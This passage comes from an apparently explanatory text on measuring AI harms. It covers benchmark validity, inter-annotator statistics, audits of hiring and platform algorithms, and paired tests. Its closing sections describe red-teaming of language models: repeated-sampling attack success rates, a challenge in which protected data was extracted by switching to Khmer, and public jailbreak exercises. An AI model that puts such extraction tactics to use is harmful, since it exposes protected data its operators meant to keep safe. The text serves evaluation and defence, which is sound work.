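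Only 213 of the measures (27%) came with an explicit criterion for judging the result, and some of those criteria were vague, such as requiring a good explanation to be "sparse". More seriously, Rismani and colleagues found no case in which anyone had traced a measurement of a component to a harm that users later experienced. Only a few papers, on energy and emissions, discussed using a measure for long-term monitoring. The collection ended in February 2024, so it contains little on the newest generative systems. One researcher did most of the coding, so the large gaps are more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

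Language-model benchmarks have some of the same problems. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences. Of the articles reviewed, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Contested definitions were common in alignment benchmarks, with targets such as "harmlessness". Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Without such estimates or tests, a reader cannot tell whether one model's better safety score is due to chance.

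Test items were often unrepresentative too. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. In 12.3%, all the items came from data that happened to be easy to get, and in another 27.0%, some did. Bean and colleagues give the example of mathematics questions from an exam that bans calculators. The examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score is weak evidence of how a model would handle larger numbers. The review covers papers up to 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

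### Why practitioners build their own

Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025) asked 12 practitioners how they used published datasets, benchmarks, metrics and tools for *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*. All 12 evaluated systems built on language models, mostly at large technology companies and AI start-ups. They knew of many instruments for measuring representational harms, but no more than two practitioners used any one instrument.

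Some instruments did not measure what they were supposed to. One participant opened a dataset meant for finding gender bias in hate speech detectors and saw that many of the examples only mentioned gender. Another had found nonsensical rows in every public benchmark the team used. Half the participants were uncomfortable with any public test data because a model's developers might have trained the model on it.

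All 12 participants had rejected instruments that were too general for their purposes. One needed workplace scenarios, but the available tests used ordinary chat. Scores could also be hard to interpret. Even with a score, one participant still had to ask, "when will this number become problematic?" This difficulty is a practical consequence of the missing criteria that Rismani and colleagues counted.

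Even good instruments were sometimes unusable. Agreements with customers ruled out sending their data to outside tools, licences ruled out some datasets, and several people had no time to search for existing instruments. One organisation wanted a short set of perhaps 30 cases that must never fail, but it was unclear how to extract them from a large benchmark. Some participants also gave low priority to harms they had no clear way of reducing. That makes sense for a busy team, but it can leave a harm unsolved because nobody collects the evidence that might justify work on a solution.

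Harvey and colleagues emailed 73 potential participants without an introduction and interviewed one. They found the others through contacts, social media and referrals, and people with complaints were probably more willing to talk. The study therefore shows what kinds of obstacles practitioners meet, but not how common each one is. Harvey and colleagues advise designers to publish the definition behind an instrument, show how scores are distributed on known datasets, and build the instrument from parts that users can replace.

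### Scoring by people and by models

Some results are easy to score. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 81.3% of benchmarks relied at least partly on exact matching, in which a program checks the model's answer against a stored one. This works for multiple-choice questions but not for deciding whether a paragraph is demeaning. For that, evaluators use human annotators (13.0% of the benchmarks) or a model judge (17.1%), a language model that assesses the text against written criteria.

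The choice of annotators affects the result. For demeaning text, Wallach and colleagues suggest that sociolinguists may be best at spotting linguistic patterns, while members of the targeted groups may notice things from experience. Crowd workers are the cheapest, they suggest, but may need more training. All annotators need guidelines with examples and counterexamples, and a pilot round to expose ambiguities. Model judges are faster and cheaper than human annotators, and evaluators commonly check them against a sample that people have labeled.

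The simplest check is the percentage of items on which two raters agree, but this can make the raters look more reliable than they are. Suppose the screening tool also writes a short summary of each applicant for recruiters, and two annotators mark 100 summaries as demeaning or acceptable. They then mark a second set of 100, which the evaluator has selected to include many demeaning ones.

| | Ordinary summaries | Selected summaries |
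|---|---|---|
| Both say demeaning | 2 | 46 |
| Only the first annotator does | 4 | 4 |
| Only the second annotator does | 4 | 4 |
| Both say acceptable | 90 | 46 |
| Observed agreement | 92% | 92% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 88.7% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.29 | 0.84 |

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

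In the ordinary batch, each annotator flagged 6 summaries in 100. If they had done so at random, both would have flagged 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.36% of the summaries and both would have passed 0.94 × 0.94 = 88.36%, so they would have agreed on 88.72% by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.92 − 0.8872) / (1 − 0.8872) = 0.29. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By a common convention, 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial".

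Kappa is unstable when harm is rare. If the annotators had agreed on four more of the ordinary summaries, two as demeaning and two as acceptable, kappa would have risen from 0.29 to 0.65. It is safest to report the counts as well. Here, the annotators agreed on only 2 of the 10 summaries that either of them flagged.

Published results show the same gap between the two statistics. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable behaviour in AI, a model judge agreed with human annotators 86.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.71. The humans agreed with one another only slightly more, at 88.9% and 0.76. *MHSafeEval* (2026), which tests models as counsellors, reports agreement of up to 86.8% between a model scorer and two experts, but a kappa of at most 0.39. The paper calls this "strong alignment", which is hard to reconcile with the kappa.

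A model judge that does well on one sample may fail on another. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reports a median kappa of 0.78 between model judges and human experts across ten studies. One judge, Claude Opus 4.6, reached 0.78 when checking ordinary medical concepts but 0.24 when the concepts had been altered.

### What disagreement can mean

Sometimes raters disagree because one of them is careless or lacks the necessary knowledge, and training or replacing that rater helps. In other cases the problem is the definition. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, had six models judge the same replies from a chatbot. When the replies concerned violence and other overt harms, the judges agreed 92% of the time on whether a reply was safe, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.60. (Alpha resembles kappa but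 works for more than two raters.) When the replies gave advice in regulated fields such as finance, or helped make decisions about people, agreement was 74% and alpha was −0.04, slightly worse than chance.

Much of the disagreement came from different ideas of safety. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most of the advice as unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not be giving it, while other judges mostly passed it. A majority vote would have hidden the question the evaluator needed to settle, which was whether a language model should give this advice at all. Other disagreements had no such justification. Gemini 2.5 Flash marked the Hindi translation of one reply as unsafe because it lacked warnings, but passed the English original, which also lacked them.

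People can also disagree because a text affects them differently. If older annotators find a summary of a 58-year-old applicant insulting and younger ones do not, averaging their answers hides that difference. Bean and colleagues recommend describing the raters and reporting the distribution of their ratings. Some disagreement remains even among specialists with a shared codebook. When two of Bean and colleagues' expert reviewers assessed the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a statistic related to kappa, so the study's counts of benchmark flaws are also approximate.

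Model judges are also harder to check against people when the people disagree. *Chain of Risk* (2026) examined unsafe content in models' written reasoning. Its model judges agreed with human annotators more closely (0.71) than the annotators agreed with one another (0.62). The judges may have been more consistent than any one person, but they could still be wrong in cases where the annotators disagreed.

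High agreement between annotators does not prove that a measurement is valid. Two annotators without disabilities might both approve a summary that calls an applicant "an inspiration to us all" for holding down a job while using a wheelchair. Their kappa could be perfect even though both missed the insult, and a judge that matched them would miss the same insult in other summaries.

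## Auditing a system that ranks people or decides about them

Systems that rank or select people produce results that an auditor can count, such as who got an interview. How much an auditor can conclude depends largely on their access. An employer that runs a CV-screening tool can export every decision, while a rejected applicant has only a rejection email. Auditors have developed audit methods for both situations and for several in between.

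### Six designs and the access they need

| Design | Access needed | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code review | Source code, ideally with settings and models | Which rules and inputs exist | Which of them are active, and how they affect people |
| Decision records | The organisation's log of inputs and outcomes | What happened to real people, by group and by job | Why it happened, and how rejected people would have done |
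| Paired inputs | The ability to submit test cases | Whether changing one attribute changes the outcome | The effect of other differences between real applicants |
| Simulated accounts | Accounts on a live service | How the service responds to a profile and its behaviour | Whether real users behave like the accounts |
| Volunteers' data | People who agree to share what they see | What those users received | What happened to everyone else |
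| Legal data requests | A legal right of access, and people willing to use it | What the organisation's own records contain about those people | Anything the organisation does not record or hand over |

An auditor who can submit inputs and see outputs, but cannot look inside the system, has black-box access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should have at least this much, because the outputs are concrete evidence about the particular system and the auditor can try cases that have not come up yet. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more. With access to a model's inner workings, or to documents about how its developer built and tested it, an auditor can scrutinise the development process and design more targeted tests. The paper also calls for auditors to disclose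 what access they had, so that readers can interpret the results.

### What the code of X shows

In 2023 the social media platform X published much of the code that chooses posts for its users' timelines. Its owner, Elon Musk, said that anyone interested would be able to work out "with reasonable accuracy" what the platform would show. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) tested how much an outsider could learn from the version X released in September 2025. Only one of the 176 algorithm audits in a review they cite had inspected source code directly.

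The release has about 615,000 lines, so Bekavac and Mayer worked backwards from the code that assembles the timeline, tracing each decision to the components that feed it. They set aside code that the current product never reaches, and recorded a "dead-end" wherever live code depended on something missing from the release. They also graded components by how much an outsider could inspect. The top grade went to components whose logic and settings were both public, the second to those whose logic was public but whose settings X kept elsewhere, the third to those where only the call to an outside service was visible, and the lowest to those that the code only named.

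They found 13 dead-ends, which covered most of what an auditor would want to know. X's ranking model predicts how likely a user is to like a post, reply to it and so on, and the code computes a weighted sum of these predictions. All 30 weights are 0.0 in the release because X sets the real values separately. An auditor can therefore see that X could reward posts that provoke replies, but can't tell whether it does.

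The 2023 code quadrupled the scores of posts from paid subscribers with a blue checkmark for users who followed them, and doubled the scores for users who did not. The 2025 code no longer applies these boosts, but it still passes the author's checkmark status to the ranking model. That model is not public, so the code doesn't show whether subscribing still buys a larger audience.

The check for unreachable code prevented some false findings. Leftover files from 2023 referred 36 times to settings that the release no longer defines, including filters against posts from "competitor" accounts. Someone searching the code for wrongdoing could easily have announced that X was suppressing its competitors, based on files that the 2025 product does not use.

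All of this describes the released code, which may differ from what X runs. The audit also did not cover the rewritten version that X published in January 2026. Bekavac and Mayer suggest using their findings to make precise requests for the missing data under European law, and pairing code audits with tests of the live platform. A code audit of the screening tool would have similar limits. It could find the fault in the text extractor, but each employer chooses the cut-off, and the code would not show how many applicants missed an interview because of the fault or the cut-off.

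### Simulated accounts, volunteers and legal requests

Many platforms adapt to each user, so outside auditors commonly test them with simulated accounts, often called sock puppets. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of advertising to minors on TikTok, describes the usual process, in which the auditor formulates a question, designs user profiles and sequences of actions to match, and analyses what the platform shows each account. On a job site, an auditor could run the same searches from two accounts that give different ages, to see whether the site shows the older user fewer well-paid jobs.

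It is hard to make test accounts behave like people. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) uses a language model to operate them, with personas drawn from survey data. It compares results within each persona, so any oddities in the model's behavior should cancel out if they are the same in every condition. *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (2025) avoided the problem by collecting rankings from a public Reddit feed for 11 months. Auditors rarely have that option with systems that make decisions about individuals.

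Results from simulated accounts can also be hard to reproduce. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) tried to repeat earlier audits and found incomplete code and, in one case, a broken link to the code. Even audits that start a few days apart can produce different results because different videos have become popular. Auditors should at least save the items their accounts received, so that others can redo the calculations.

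Volunteers behave realistically because they are real users. *Tackling the Algorithmic Control Crisis* (Bodo, Helberger and colleagues, 2017) describes Robin, a browser plug-in for monitoring the personalised content that consenting users encounter on approved websites. But volunteers can only share what reaches their screens, so they may need to use the law to see what a company has stored about them.

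In the UK and the EU, people can demand a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them. Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, used this right to audit how Uber pays its drivers. Working with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers, they combined the records of 258 UK drivers, covering more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. They wanted to know what changed after Uber introduced "dynamic pricing" in early 2023. Until then, Uber kept a fixed share of each fare, most recently 25%. Afterwards, the fare and the driver's pay varied separately, and Uber stopped showing drivers what passengers had paid.

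Uber said that its share of fares had remained stable, and the mean was still 25%, but the median had risen to 29%. The mean and median can differ like this because the share now varied so much between trips. On some trips Uber kept more than half the fare, while on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. Its share also tended to be larger on more expensive trips. Uber's revenue per hour of driving, after paying the driver, rose by 38%, from £8.47 in 2020–22 to £11.70 in 2023–24. Of the 114 drivers with records for both the year before and the year after the change, 93 earned less per hour afterwards.

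The drivers also influenced what the researchers measured. In a workshop, 15 drivers discussed draft charts, including one that compared two definitions of working time. Average pay in 2020–24 was £29.46 an hour when only the time spent driving to passengers and carrying them was counted, as Uber prefers, and £15.98 when time spent waiting for a job was also counted, as an employment tribunal had done. Both figures are before fuel, insurance and maintenance costs.

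The evidence that Uber's share changed is stronger than the evidence that dynamic pricing lowered pay, because passenger demand and the number of drivers also changed during the same period. The data on Uber's share has a one-year gap starting in February 2022, when a field in the records stopped showing the passenger's fare. Drivers who sign up with a workers' rights group may also have had more trouble with Uber than most of the roughly 100,000 drivers in the UK.

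### Comparing groups in decision records

An employer auditing its own screening tool can use its own records instead of recruiting volunteers. Suppose a large employer exports 10,000 decisions and knows which applicants were qualified because recruiters assessed everyone during a trial. Group A has 6,000 applicants, of whom 3,000 are qualified, and group B has 4,000, of whom 1,600 are qualified. The table shows the tool's actual results, followed by two hypothetical alternatives for group B.

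| | Group A | Group B, actual | Group B, same error rates as A | Group B, same selection rate and precision as A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants advanced | 1,500 | 720 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Unqualified applicants advanced | 300 | 160 | 240 | 200 |
| Selection rate | 30% | 22% | 26% | 30% |
| Impact ratio | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| True positive rate | 50% | 45% | 50% | 62.5% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 6.7% | 10% | 8.3% |
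| Precision | 83% | 82% | 77% | 83% |

The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest one, here 22% / 30% = 0.73. Under the "four-fifths rule" in US employment guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate if the gap is also statistically significant. (The US agency that enforces employment discrimination law is close to withdrawing those guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, but auditors can still calculate the ratio.)

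The tool advances 45% of qualified applicants in group B and 50% of those in group A. Equalising its error rates would narrow the gap in selection rates but not close it. With group A's error rates, the tool would advance 800 qualified and 240 unqualified people from group B, or 26% of the group, and the impact ratio would rise to 0.87. Half of the original eight-point gap comes from the different error rates, and the other half arises because 50% of group A's applicants are qualified, compared with 40% of group B's.

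### Why the measures conflict

The remaining gap follows from how the rates fit together:

selection rate = (true positive rate × share qualified) + (false positive rate × share unqualified)

If two groups have the same error rates, the gap between their selection rates is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, multiplied by the difference in the share qualified. Here, that is (0.50 − 0.10) × (0.50 − 0.40) = 0.04, or four points. The gap disappears only if the groups have equal shares of qualified people or if the tool advances qualified and unqualified people at the same rate, which would make it useless. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) reaches the same result. Perfect prediction would not remove the gap, although *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide to Selecting Context-Appropriate Fairness* (2024) lists it as another exception. A perfect tool would advance 50% of group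 A and 40% of group B, for an impact ratio of 0.80.

Equal error rates would also make precision less equal. Group B has more unqualified applicants for each qualified one, so if the tool lets through a tenth of the unqualified applicants in each group, mistakes will make up a larger share of group B's shortlist. Precision would drop to 77% for group B, compared with 83% for group A, and recruiters might come to trust the tool's recommendations less for group B.

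The last column shows that groups A and B can have equal selection rates and equal precision, but their true positive rates then have to differ. The tool would find 62.5% of the qualified people in group B and only 50% of those in group A, so qualified applicants in group A could reasonably complain.

In the 2010s, Chouldechova and Kleinberg et al. proved versions of this conflict, mostly with predictions of reoffending in mind. According to *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017), equal error rates and equally reliable predictions conflict unless the groups have the same share of positive cases or the system separates the cases perfectly. Neither exception is likely in hiring. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) extends the analysis from particular combinations of measures to any finite checklist. It also shows that an employer can't avoid the problem by deleting information. If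 the groups have different shares of qualified people, removing every trace of group membership from the data, both overall and among qualified and unqualified people separately, leaves nothing that predicts who is qualified.

The auditor therefore has to decide which measure best matches the harm. If the main concern is that qualified people lose interviews, the true positive rate is the closest match. The false positive rate is a poorer choice, and *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against using equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness at all. One weakness is that the rate can change even when the tool treats existing applicants exactly as before. Suppose, in the example, that 1,500 more people from group A apply, all plainly unsuited to the job, and the tool rejects them all. Group A's false positive rate falls from 10% to 6.7%, the same as group B's. Its selection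 rate falls from 30% to 24%, which raises the impact ratio to 0.92. The true positive rates and the precision do not change.

### When "qualified" is biased

Outside a trial like this one, the label "qualified" would usually come from something like past managers' ratings, which can be as poor a proxy as medical costs were in the study by Obermeyer and colleagues. The recruiters' assessments in the trial could also be biased.

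Suppose the assessors in the example overlooked 400 qualified people in group B, perhaps because they undervalued foreign degrees, and the tool rejected all 400. Group B would actually have 2,000 qualified applicants, and the tool's true positive rate for the group would be 720/2,000 = 36% instead of 45%. The two groups would also have equal shares of qualified people, so the measures would no longer conflict. The difference in shares that seemed to explain half of the selection gap would have come from the assessors' errors.

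An auditor can't detect a problem with the labels by recalculating the rates, since they all use the same labels. The auditor needs outside evidence, such as a second assessment by people who cannot see the first, or a trial in which the employer interviews some applicants regardless of their scores. The impact ratio helps because it doesn't require the labels, but it can't distinguish a biased tool from a real difference between the groups of applicants.

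### When pooling jobs hides harm

When the employer uses the tool for more than one role, such as engineering and customer support, a group's overall selection rate also depends on which jobs its members apply for.

| | Group A | Group B | Impact ratio for group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 60 of 500 (12%) | 0.60 |
| Support | 120 of 200 (60%) | 210 of 500 (42%) | 0.70 |
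| Both jobs pooled | 320 of 1,200 (26.7%) | 270 of 1,000 (27.0%) | 1.01 |

Group B does much worse in both jobs, but slightly better in the pooled figures. This happens because half of group B applied for support, where the tool advances many people, while five-sixths of group A applied for engineering, where it advances few. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

Pooling can also produce a false alarm. If the tool had advanced 20% of engineering applicants and 60% of support applicants in both groups, the pooled rates would have been 26.7% for group A and 40% for group B. The impact ratio for group A would have been 0.67, even though the tool favoured neither group in either job.

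The remedy is to compare people who applied for the same job before adding up the results. At each job's overall selection rate, about 87 of group B's engineering applicants and 236 of its support applicants would have advanced. Only 60 and 210 did, so group B is about 52 people short.

### Four million real applications

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, found this problem in a system that real employers had used. The Stanford-led team obtained the decision records of pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants with online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. The data covered about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers from 2018 to 2022. Pymetrics provided the data under an agreement that it could not edit or veto the research.

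In the pooled data, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of applications from white people, 56.8% from Hispanic people, 53.3% from Asian people and 52.5% from Black people. The lowest impact ratio was therefore about 0.90, above the four-fifths threshold. The company's own researchers had reported similar results.

The results for individual positions were worse. Black applicants faced adverse impact, meaning an impact ratio below 0.8 and a statistically significant gap, in 10.6% of the positions with enough data. Those positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black people. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3% of positions and 14.7% of applications. If pymetrics had recommended Black and Asian applicants for these positions at the same rate as the most successful group, about 41,000 more of their applications would have advanced. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias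 and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the researchers, gives 26% as the share of Black applicants affected, but the paper's figure for applicants is 30.7%.

Stanford HAI illustrates the effect of pooling with a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs, so the opposite biases cancel out when the results are pooled. In the engineering and support example, both biases run in the same direction, and the pattern of applications hides them. Auditors need to check for both kinds of hidden bias.

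An earlier audit of the same company was more reassuring. In *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021), Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues read pymetrics' source code and confirmed that, as promised, the company tested each model before deployment on a dataset with equal proportions of people from each protected group, and deployed only models that satisfied the four-fifths rule. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, although the outside auditors state that the company did not alter their methods or results. The two audits may both be correct, because Wilson and colleagues checked the company's pre-launch testing, while Bommasani and colleagues examined outcomes for actual applicants, who may have differed from the people in the test data.

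Only about 40% of applicants in the new data stated their race, and the researchers expect that this led them to underestimate adverse impact. They also do not know whom the employers finally hired. Adverse impact does not prove illegal discrimination, since an employer may be able to show that a test is necessary for the job.

### Rejected everywhere

The same records show what happened to people who applied to several employers, which no single employer could see. Bommasani and colleagues call it systemic rejection when pymetrics recommends someone for none of the positions they applied to. This happened to 10% of people who applied to four positions and 4% of those who applied to ten.

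Some people will be rejected from every job they apply for even if each decision is independent. Pymetrics rejected 41.8% of applications on average, so the chance of being rejected every time would be roughly 3% for someone who applied to four jobs (0.418⁴) and about 0.02% for someone who applied to ten (0.418¹⁰). The researchers calculated a more careful baseline from the actual rejection rate of each position, and the observed rates were significantly higher than this baseline for every number of applications. One likely reason is that pymetrics stores a person's game results and reuses them for 330 days. In a few cases, different employers used the same model, so a second application could not produce a different score.

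The researchers also had pymetrics run 939 of the applicants through 495 of its models. Even the least successful applicant was recommended by 52 of them. But people rarely apply for every kind of job. When the simulation limited each person to models that had assessed similar applicants, it took 25 applications to bring the chance of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

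It is less clear how much of this is due to sharing a vendor. People badly suited to most jobs would also face repeated rejection from employers acting separately, and the study had no independent measure of applicants' suitability. The researchers compared their results with an experiment by Kline and colleagues, who had sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, the rate of total rejection was close to what independent decisions would produce. But Kline and colleagues had designed the CVs to be about equally appealing, so the companies had little reason to agree on whom to reject. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of a shared vendor from real differences between applicants. Either way, a person whom the games misjudge gets the same bad result from many employers, and an audit of one employer would count only one rejection.

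### How many people an audit needs

Analysing each job separately leaves fewer people in each comparison, and a gap between small groups may be chance. Bommasani and colleagues used a standard test for the difference between two selection rates:

z = (rate A − rate B) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n_A + 1/n_B)]

p is the selection rate of both groups combined, and n_A and n_B are the numbers of applicants in groups A and B. By convention, a gap is statistically significant if z is at least 1.96. If the tool selected both groups at the same rate, chance would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 5% of the time.

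Take the gap of 30% against 22% from the screening example:

| Applicants per group | Advanced from A and B | z | 95% confidence interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 and 22 | 1.29 | −4 to 20 points |
| 1,000 | 300 and 220 | 4.08 | 4 to 12 points |

With 100 people per group, the result is consistent with a large disadvantage for group B, but also with a small advantage. With 1,000 per group, chance is a very unlikely explanation. An auditor who wants an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of this size needs about 470 people per group.

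A small employer may never have enough applicants for a statistically significant result. If 15 of 30 applicants from group A advance and only 9 of 30 from group B, the impact ratio is 0.60, but the difference is not statistically significant (z = 1.58). It would be a mistake to report that the tool had no adverse impact. The auditor could instead report the confidence interval, collect more data, or add up the shortfalls across several jobs. In very large samples, even a gap of half a percentage point can be statistically significant, so it makes sense to also require a low impact ratio before reporting adverse impact.

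Testing many jobs also produces false alarms. In the Stanford study, 136 of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants met both conditions for adverse impact before correction. Bommasani and colleagues then applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which aims to keep false alarms to 5% of the positions flagged, and about 82 remained. They point out that the uncorrected count may matter just as much to a regulator deciding which employers to investigate.

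### Paired tests

A paired test can detect smaller effects because the two applicants in each pair differ in only one respect. Suppose an auditor makes two copies of each of 500 CVs, one with a name common in group A and the other with a name common in group B. The screening tool then scores all 1,000 copies.

| | B-named copy advances | B-named copy rejected |
|---|---|---|
| A-named copy advances | 110 | 40 |
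| A-named copy rejected | 20 | 330 |

The tool treats both copies alike in 440 pairs, which provide no evidence of a preference. In the other 60, it favours the A-named copy 40 times and the B-named copy 20 times. If the name made no difference on average, these pairs should split about 30 to 30. McNemar's test for paired data gives z = (40 − 20) / √60 = 2.58, so chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 1% of the time.

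Overall, 30% of the A-named copies and 26% of the B-named copies advanced. If those rates had come from two separate groups of 500 people, z would have been 1.41 and the auditor could not have ruled out chance.

The auditor should report both the net disadvantage for group B, which is 20 pairs in 500 (4 percentage points), and the share of pairs in which changing the name altered the outcome, which is 60 in 500 (12%). If those 60 pairs had split evenly, the net disadvantage would have been zero, but the name would still have affected who got an interview in 12% of pairs. If the tool is built on a language model, some of the 60 changes may be random, because such tools can give different answers to identical inputs. The auditor should check for this by submitting some CVs twice with the same name before attributing the changes to the names. Using many names also helps, because a single one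 may suggest an age or social class as well as a group.

Name-swapping mainly tests for what American lawyers call disparate treatment, in which someone fares worse directly because of a protected attribute such as race. It can miss disparate impact, in which an apparently neutral process produces very different outcomes for different groups. If the tool penalises career breaks and more people in group B have them, both copies of a CV contain the same break and get the same penalty, so the test shows no difference, however many applicants from group B the penalty excludes. A tool that deletes names before scoring would pass perfectly, as would pymetrics' models, which scored how people played games and did not use names.

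The auditor can extend the test by varying other details, such as universities, sports or gaps in employment. Each addition makes the fictitious applicants more like real members of the two groups, but also makes the result harder to interpret. An employer has little legitimate reason to care whether an applicant played netball or rugby. But if one applicant spent three years on childcare while the other worked, they also differ in experience, and the auditor has to decide whether a lower score for the first is a harm or a fair assessment.

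## Testing generative models and agents

Suppose the vendor of the CV-screening tool adds a chatbot that answers applicants' questions, such as how to explain a gap between jobs. The chatbot writes replies rather than selecting applicants, so an auditor can't compute a selection rate for it. Many replies to the same question could be acceptable. Applicants can also phrase their questions in endless ways, so no test can include them all.

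Harm also depends on the situation. Advice to leave an old conviction off a job application might be right for someone applying to work in a warehouse, but someone applying to work in a school might lose their job by following it. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* that an evaluator has to consider who is asking and how they will use the reply.

Some tests measure how often a model misbehaves in a defined set of cases. Others search for any case of misbehaviour, which shows that a failure exists but not how common it is. Developers need the rate of misbehaviour to tell whether a new version is safer than the old one, but a single failure can be more useful if it reveals a harm that nobody had listed.

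### Benchmarks of harmful behaviour

Researchers build a benchmark of harmful behaviour by writing a fixed list of requests that a model ought to refuse. An evaluator sends each request to the model, and a person or a model judge decides whether the reply is harmful. The attack success rate is the share of requests that get a harmful reply, and it covers only the requests on the list. Writing good requests takes time, but anyone can then run them on a new model with little effort.

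Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, re-examined a published list of 160 requests, ten for each of 16 kinds of content that AI companies restrict. Without any attempt to trick them, models had given supposedly harmful replies to between 31% and 52% of the requests. But many of the requests were innocuous, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps, so a model could get a bad safety score for answering them helpfully. Of the ten requests about political activities, the researchers thought that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, clearly not break it in two, and be borderline in the other seven.

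The rate also depends on how many tries each request gets. If a model gives a harmful reply with probability p on each independent try, the chance of at least one harmful reply in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 1%, that chance reaches 98% after 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues criticise a paper that reported success rates of 89% for one attack method and 31% for another, and concluded that the first was more effective. The first method picked the most promising of 392 replies, while the second generated one reply per request.

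The researchers then put the 160 requests to Llama 2, a model from 2023, without any attack. They asked each one 50 times, at a setting that makes replies more random, and 83% of the requests got at least one harmful reply. The best of 17 published attack methods had reached 88% with about 50 tries, as scored by a different judge, so much of its apparent effectiveness may have come from repetition. Comparing a rate based on one try with a rate based on many is meaningless, because the first is closer to what an ordinary user would encounter and the second is closer to what a determined attacker could achieve.

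Errors by a model judge can distort comparisons too. In an example from the same paper, two models misbehave half the time, but one scores 46% and the other 60% because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each.

### Prompts that vary the person and the topic

Benchmark requests often give no information about who is asking. In a structured prompt set, the evaluator writes templates and systematically varies the person and the topic. Testing the applicants' chatbot with ten applicant descriptions and twelve topics, five times for each combination, would produce 600 replies. The evaluator could then check whether the chatbot discourages older or disabled applicants more often than others who ask the same thing. This extends the paired test to written advice. Most of the work is in scoring, since reading 600 replies at two minutes each takes 20 hours.

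The method calculates rates from 60 replies for each applicant description, but only five for each combination of person and topic. The repeats show how much the replies vary by chance, as the duplicate CVs do in a paired test. IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, saw such variation in a 2026 exercise in which more than 80 participants from 14 Asian countries tried to extract protected information from simulated apps. According to its *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), an app could protect its data from a prompt on one occasion and reveal it in response to the same prompt on another.

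Language also made a difference. In one comparison, a participant needed more than an hour and 58 techniques to get the information in English, but one simple question was enough in Khmer. This proves the app had a gap in its protection, but doesn't show how often such gaps occur. To measure that, an evaluator would need to run the same prompts many times in both languages.

The grid covers only the people and topics its designer thought of, and it can't show what happens over months of personalised conversation. The descriptions can also be artificial, since few applicants would begin a question by announcing their age and nationality, and a chatbot may react to the announcement itself.

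### Red teaming by experts

Expert red teamers choose their own prompts and change their approach based on how a system responds. The vendor might recruit an employment lawyer, a disability adviser and a security engineer to examine the chatbot. Their time is the main expense. Because they follow promising leads instead of sampling cases, they mostly show that failures exist rather than how often they occur.

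In November 2024 the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute held an exercise to see whether testers could get a model to reproduce copyrighted material, such as passages from novels. *Red Teaming for Generative AI, Report on a Copyright-Focused Exercise* (2025) reports that 42 doctors, computer scientists and other specialists took part in four mixed teams. The two-hour session used 84 hours of expert time, not counting preparation and analysis. Copying is convenient to test for because testers can compare the output with the original word for word. Most social harms have no such reference text, and Bullwinkel (2024), in *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, describes them as "pervasive but difficult to measure".

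An employer can also restrict what its experts look for. *Organization Matters* (2025) includes an interview with someone who oversees a system that writes comments under people's social media posts. The team works from a predetermined list of keywords. Such a list could catch an insult but would miss a cheerful comment under a post about a funeral.

### Red teaming by the public

Public exercises recruit many more people, partly to find harms that a company's own staff would overlook. The best known is the 2023 DEF CON exercise with 21 predefined categories. Over two and a half days, 2,244 people tested eight language models in more than 17,000 conversations, according to the organisers' summary reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024).

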